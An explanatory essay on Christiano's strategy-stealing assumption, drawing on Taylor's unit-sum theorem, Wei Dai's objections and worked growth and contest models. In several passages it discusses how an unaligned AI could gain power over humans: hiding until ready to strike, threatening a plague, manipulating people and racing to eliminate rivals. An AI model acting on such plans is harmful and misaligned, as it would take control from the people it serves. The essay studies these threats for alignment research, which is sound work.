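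This baseline matters because paths can vary for reasons unrelated to the goal. In the maze with two equally short routes, Arghal and colleagues compared trips with and without the key. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of elements that two paths share divided by the number that appear in either. The similarity averaged about 66%, with a spread of about 36 percentage points, even though the target was the same. If paths in the new test varied as much, researchers would need roughly 200 pairs of runs in each group to reliably detect a difference of 10 percentage points.

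Researchers could then apply all three measures of overlap: the number of steps the agents share before they first differ, the distance between their visit distributions, and the value an agent loses by following the other's path. To measure that loss, they could stop the hospital agent at various times, replace its holdings with those the paperclip agent had at the same moment, and let it continue. If it built nearly as many hospitals as it would have with its own holdings, the two paths were about equally good for its purpose up to that point, even if the agents had bought different things.

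The test should also vary the horizon and how easily agents can convert their stocks. If the reasoning behind the turnpike theorems holds, a longer horizon should make the paths more similar when agents can convert their stocks, but not when they can't.

Finally, the agents should run alone, to test whether their goals lead them to follow the same path. They should also run together in one world, with both able to adapt, to test whether they stay on that path when each can take what the other needs. The human in Harris and Suo's mazes couldn't adapt, so their results don't show how two equally capable rivals would behave.

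## Must an aligned agent follow the unaligned agent's path to keep its share of influence?

An aligned agent could keep its share of influence while taking different steps from an unaligned one and accumulating quite different things. Christiano's assumption only requires the aligned agent to have an analogous strategy that wins about as much flexible influence.

The original strategy-stealing argument in game theory shows that in some games the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had one. The first player could make any opening move, ignore it, and then answer the second player's moves with that same strategy. If the strategy called for a square the first player had already marked, the first player could mark any free square instead, because an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.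 The proof doesn't identify the stolen strategy or even one good move for the first player. Nor does it involve imitating an opponent move by move, which always leaves the imitator one move behind.

### Ninety-nine copies of one policy

In *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, Jessica Taylor proves the result behind Christiano's argument about 99 groups of humans. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a share that is never negative, and the shares always add up to 1. The shares may also depend on an unknown fact about the world. The game is symmetric if players who swap actions also swap shares, so nobody starts in a better position than anyone else.

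Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1. Taylor proves that if the coalition knows the other players' policies (their odds of choosing each action), it can get at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average, whatever the unknown fact is. With 99 humans and one AI, k is 100, and each human chooses independently using the AI's odds. By symmetry, each of the 100 players then expects a share of 0.01.

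Even exact copying of this kind doesn't make the actions match. If the AI digs at a northern or a southern site with equal probability, a human who copies its policy also picks a site at random, independently of the AI. The two dig at the same site only half the time, but their expected shares are equal.

The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities, and a commenter under Taylor's post pointed out that a majority can even lose a symmetric game in which gains and losses cancel out. For example, suppose five players each choose red or blue. Those who chose the more popular colour pay 1 each, and the others divide the money. Two players who agree to choose different colours always beat the other three, who lose 0.5 in total if they split two and one, and 3 if they all choose the same colour. Two of the three could do the same, but the fifth player would have no partner and would pay for both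 pairs' gains. This matters little when the majority is large. A coalition of 97 players facing a coalition of three still gets at least 32/33 of the total, or about 97%.

Minorities get no guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which everyone names a number and the players who named the most popular one divide the total. If there are 1,000 numbers, a majority can pick one at random and all name it, so each outsider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting anything.

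Taylor also sees a major problem with applying her theorem to the real world. The best way for an agent to gain resources depends on its circumstances, such as its location, but the actions in her game don't depend on circumstances. For example, a company in Chile can't copy a Norwegian rival's plan to dam the nearest fjord. She suggests treating an action as a rule for choosing a plan based on one's own circumstances, such as finding the cheapest local source of power and buying it. But she thinks it isn't obvious how to infer such a rule from another agent's policy.

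Much of this difficulty doesn't arise with money, which is why Christiano's bank account example is persuasive. An aligned AI can buy and sell the same shares as an unaligned one, because whether a trade is good doesn't depend on what the owner will do with the profits. Christiano thinks most resource gathering is like this.

He gives other examples that are harder to copy. Someone might gain influence by working mainly with people who share their values. This works better the more such people there are, so a majority can copy it from a minority but not vice versa. Or a parliament might have obscure rules that allow a manoeuvre favouring one set of values. The other side may have no equivalent manoeuvre, and its best response might be to set up a different parliament.

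### Planning without a final goal

In the comments under Christiano's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai worried that an unaligned AI might find a long-term strategy that an aligned AI could neither observe nor understand. Christiano replied that he imagined the aligned AI using whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its strategy, rather than watching its rival and copying it.

Dai asked how an aligned AI could follow an unaligned AI's path. An unaligned AI presumably applies a planning algorithm to its final goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips. An aligned AI can't literally do the same, because its principals don't yet know what they want in the long run, so it has no final goal to plan for.

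Christiano answered that the assumption was supposed to cover this. Under the assumption, a good plan for having a long-term impact can be translated into a plan for acquiring flexible influence. Dai then asked whether the aligned AI would plan for the unaligned AI's goal and translate the result, or just look for flexible influence from the start. Christiano said it would look for flexible influence from the start, and in the worst case would search for what is useful for many long-term goals.

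Christiano's choice affects the AI's path. An AI that first planned for paperclips and then translated the plan would probably stay close to the paperclip agent's path. If the AI instead looks for broadly useful things, it will stay close to that path only if the best plan for paperclips is also broadly useful.

Dai next objected that users may not realise which resources are valuable, whether these are physical resources, strategic locations, reputations or technologies with long lead times. Christiano replied that a user who expects other agents' resources to prove more useful would think it better for their own AI to gather the same things.

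Dai responded with an example in which he plays chess against a superhuman AI and can see that it is getting better positions. Knowing this doesn't help him play better. His only remedy is to hand every decision to an AI of his own that aims directly at winning rather than following his ideas about how to win.

This is a strong objection to an AI that needs its user's approval for each kind of resource it seeks. But chess players can safely hand over their decisions because winning is easy to define, and nobody can yet define what humanity should want in the long run. Christiano proposes a compromise between requiring such approval and handing over every decision, in which the AI decides which resources are worth gathering and its principals control them once it has them.

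Dai doubted that Christiano could justify this compromise. In earlier writing, Christiano had described AIs that serve very narrow preferences, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. Dai suspected him of assuming narrow preferences when he argued that AI would be safe and broad ones when he argued that it could compete. Christiano replied that the narrow designs were only a step in training. He said the AI that people finally used would learn from a smarter one, whose estimates of what resources are worth would draw on everything unaligned AIs know about their value. Whether anyone can build such an AI depends on alignment methods and can't be settled by power-seeking theorems.

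*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* says that people might fail to match an AI's strategy because they may not understand it or may be unable to carry it out. A human Go player can know that the program AlphaGo searches through huge numbers of possible continuations and still be unable to do the same. Sometimes more detailed knowledge makes up for a lack of skill. A hedge fund with no machine-learning engineers gains little from hearing that a rival has trained a model on market data, but it could use the rival's code and data. The essay also suggests that humans could copy an AI's ways of thinking instead of its actions. If an AI planned to gain power by killing everyone, people couldn't usefully imitate the plan, but they might use the reasoning behind it for something else.

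The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger treats strategy-stealing as a property of a single AI, which has it if it is equally good at pursuing all the goals people might give it. Suppose an AI can raise a company's profits by 30% but can improve its customers' lives by only 3%, because profits are easier to measure. Even if it obeys every instruction, the people who care most about profits will gain influence over everyone else. A critic asked why people couldn't just tell such an AI to hold back on the goals it understands until it understands the others. Holding back would preserve the balance among human values, but it would slow the AI down while less patient rivals kept growing. The critic also doubted that skill can be separated from goals, or that being equally good at everything makes sense without a particular environment.

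### Three ways to fall behind

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption might fail. Lukas Finnveden sorted nine of them into three groups. The other two were that values gradually change between generations and that our choices might matter partly through simulations of civilisations like ours.

In Finnveden's first group, some goals make it easier to gain influence. Christiano thinks alignment itself is the most important case. If every very capable AI inevitably wanted paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wanted paperclips and a terrible one for everyone else. Similarly, it may be easier to build an effective organisation around goals that are easy to check. Simple goals also make it easier to cooperate. Two AIs with explicit goals could agree on an exact compromise between those goals and act as one, while humans would need some way to govern what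 they produced together.

Christiano thinks people could mostly solve the cooperation problem. For example, 99 groups could pool their resources and hold a lottery, with the winner deciding how to use everything. Each group would keep the same expected influence, and together they would gain the advantages of size. They could also bargain before the draw about what the winner may do.

In the second group of cases, the total isn't fixed, so Taylor's theorem doesn't apply. Christiano imagines that agents with 1% of the world's resources threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. Suppose a failed threat leaves everyone with nothing. The minority then risks its 1% for a chance at 50%, so the threat is worth making if it has more than a 2% chance of success. The same threat isn't worth making for the majority, because it would risk its 99% for a chance at 100% and would need a better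 than 99% chance of success.

Small groups also have less reason to spend on things that benefit everyone. Suppose the majority repeatedly spends 2% of its holdings on reducing the risk of human extinction, and the minority never contributes. If their holdings otherwise grow equally fast, the minority's share rises from 1% to about 7% after the majority has contributed a hundred times. The majority may still be right to contribute every time, because stopping in order to match the minority's growth would leave everyone in danger.

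Christiano defends the fixed total mainly by appealing to the very long run, when he thinks the available resources will depend mostly on distant stars. Human choices might change the date when people reach those stars by decades, a tiny difference compared with astronomical events that take billions of years. But this shows only that the resources are roughly fixed if nobody destroys them.

The third group is about humans wanting things besides influence. Suppose an unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources devotes everything to shaping the distant future, and humans devote only a tenth of their 99%. The AI then contributes about 9% of all the resources spent on the future. Christiano regarded this as a one-time advantage, which the majority might even reverse by taxing savers. Dai thought this was too glib. If people would decide on reflection that they should have cared more about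 the distant future, a one-time loss of influence could still deprive them of much of what they valued.

Humans also want to stay alive, and an aligned AI needs them alive to find out what they want. An unaligned AI could exploit this by threatening to release a plague, though machines also depend on fragile infrastructure. It could also try to change people's minds, since an AI that does whatever a person wants is vulnerable to anyone who can manipulate that person. An aligned agent may therefore have to use resources for medicine, shelters and protection from manipulation that a paperclip maximizer could use for growth. Christiano thinks that in the extreme case people could put themselves into storage or avoid contact with others, but many would refuse.

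An aligned agent would also refuse some methods of gathering resources. Christiano accepts that agents without scruples could pull ahead, and that strong scruples probably break the assumption unless the majority can agree to crush anyone who lacks them. Dai imagined that the fastest way to gain resources might involve creating simulated minds that suffer. An unaligned AI might even choose such a method so that others would refuse to copy it. Christiano wasn't sure that this was possible.

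Readers doubted the assumption more than Christiano did. In a poll attached to his post, 23 people estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act as if it were true. The median was 28%, and only four answers were above 50%. Finnveden gave 21% and Turner 45%. Respondents chose whether to vote, so the poll doesn't measure expert opinion.

### Rivals for the same mine

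If both agents need the same resources, they have reason to take the same steps but also to obstruct each other. In Harris and Suo's mazes, for example, the human and the AI valued the same kinds of position, but the human did worse when the AI was in a good one.

Suppose two agents compete for a mine worth 80 units, and each gets a fraction of it equal to its fraction of their combined effort. Each unit of effort uses up one unit of an agent's resources. If one agent spends 20 units, the other does best by also spending 20. When both do so, each gets half the mine, worth 40, for a net gain of 20. If they had agreed to split the mine evenly without a contest, each would have gained 40. By competing, they follow the same path and keep equal shares, but together they use up 40 units, half the mine's value.

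Now suppose the aligned agent refuses to use the methods that take the fewest resources, so it must spend two units for each unit of effort. If each agent makes its best reply to the other, both spend about 17.8 units, but the aligned agent gets only a third of the mine. Its net gain is 8.9 units, while its rival's is 35.6. Both agents pursue the same resource and spend the same amount, yet the rival gains four times as much.

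Being first can matter even more. Suppose 99 human groups and one AI, all equally capable, race to claim a single prize. Each has a 1% chance of winning, so the humans together have a 99% chance, as Taylor's theorem implies. If the AI starts a day earlier and that is enough to win, the humans get nothing, even if they take the same steps a day later.

The most worrying prize of this kind is the ability to eliminate one's rivals. Christiano's aligned AI can think of an attack without seeing one first, so it won't necessarily react too late. But a small unaligned AI might hide until it is ready, and people can't strike first against an AI they don't know exists. Even if they knew about it, many would refuse to kill everyone who might be helping it.

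A majority that does know about its rival can stop it instead of keeping pace with it. Christiano ends his post by pointing out that a large coalition of humans can stop a minority from doing something bad. The coalition might shut down the rival's data centres or refuse to trade with it. These steps would preserve the humans' share of influence without resembling anything the rival did.

### What flexibility costs

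A paperclip agent can specialise as soon as that is advantageous, but an aligned agent may have to wait until its principals know what they want. Suppose specialised resources grow by 10% a period and flexible ones by 8%. After 50 periods, one unit grows to about 117 if specialised and 47 if kept flexible, so the agent that specialised at the start has about 2.5 times as much.

The aligned agent may still be right to wait. Suppose its principals have four possible long-run aims, all equally likely, and a stock specialised for one is useless for the others. Specialising at random gives them 117 useful units a quarter of the time, or about 29 on average. Staying flexible gives them 47 every time. The aligned agent should specialise early only if it has at least about a 40% chance of choosing the right aim. The paperclip agent already knows its aim, so it should specialise immediately, and the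 aligned agent falls behind even though both are following their best plans.

Copying the paperclip agent could be worse than falling behind. Dai briefly considered that an unaligned AI might use up things that matter for human goals to get things that matter for its own. An aligned AI that did the same might discover too late what it had destroyed. Dai set this aside because Christiano had described the approach as temporary, lasting perhaps a thousand years, until people reached most of the universe's resources.

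The agent falls less far behind if the wait is shorter. If the principals work out what they want after 20 periods, and their agent can convert its flexible stock without loss, it can then specialise and grow by 10% a period like its rival. After 50 periods it has about 81 units, 69% as much as the agent that specialised at once. It never catches up, but after it specialises it falls no further behind in relative terms.

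These figures assume that the specialised stock grows faster. The turnpike theorems describe economies where a convertible mix of goods grows fastest, so an aligned agent can stay flexible for most of the period without slowing its growth. Which assumption fits a world with powerful AI is an empirical question. Computing power might be useful for almost any aim and grow faster than anything else, while trust among a particular group of people might be slow to build and useless to a paperclip agent.

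Whether the aligned agent keeps its share depends on the two agents' growth rates, not on how many of their steps match. In the table, both agents start with the same amount and accumulate for 50 periods.

| How the two agents accumulate | Periods with matching steps | Unaligned agent's stock ÷ aligned agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Different assets, both growing by 10% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Same assets for 25 periods, then 10% against 8% | 25 | 1.58 |
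| Same assets for 5 periods, then 10% against 8% | 5 | 2.28 |
| Different assets, 10% against 8% | 0 | 2.50 |

The agents in the first pair never take the same step, but they stay level. The agents in the third pair look identical for five periods, but this barely reduces the final gap between them. After another 50 periods, the first pair are still level, while the unaligned agent in the third pair has 5.7 times as much as the aligned one.

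Timing matters as well. If the aligned agent made each of the unaligned agent's moves five periods later, and both grew by 10% per period once they had started, the aligned agent would have 62% as much influence as its rival, even after a thousand periods.
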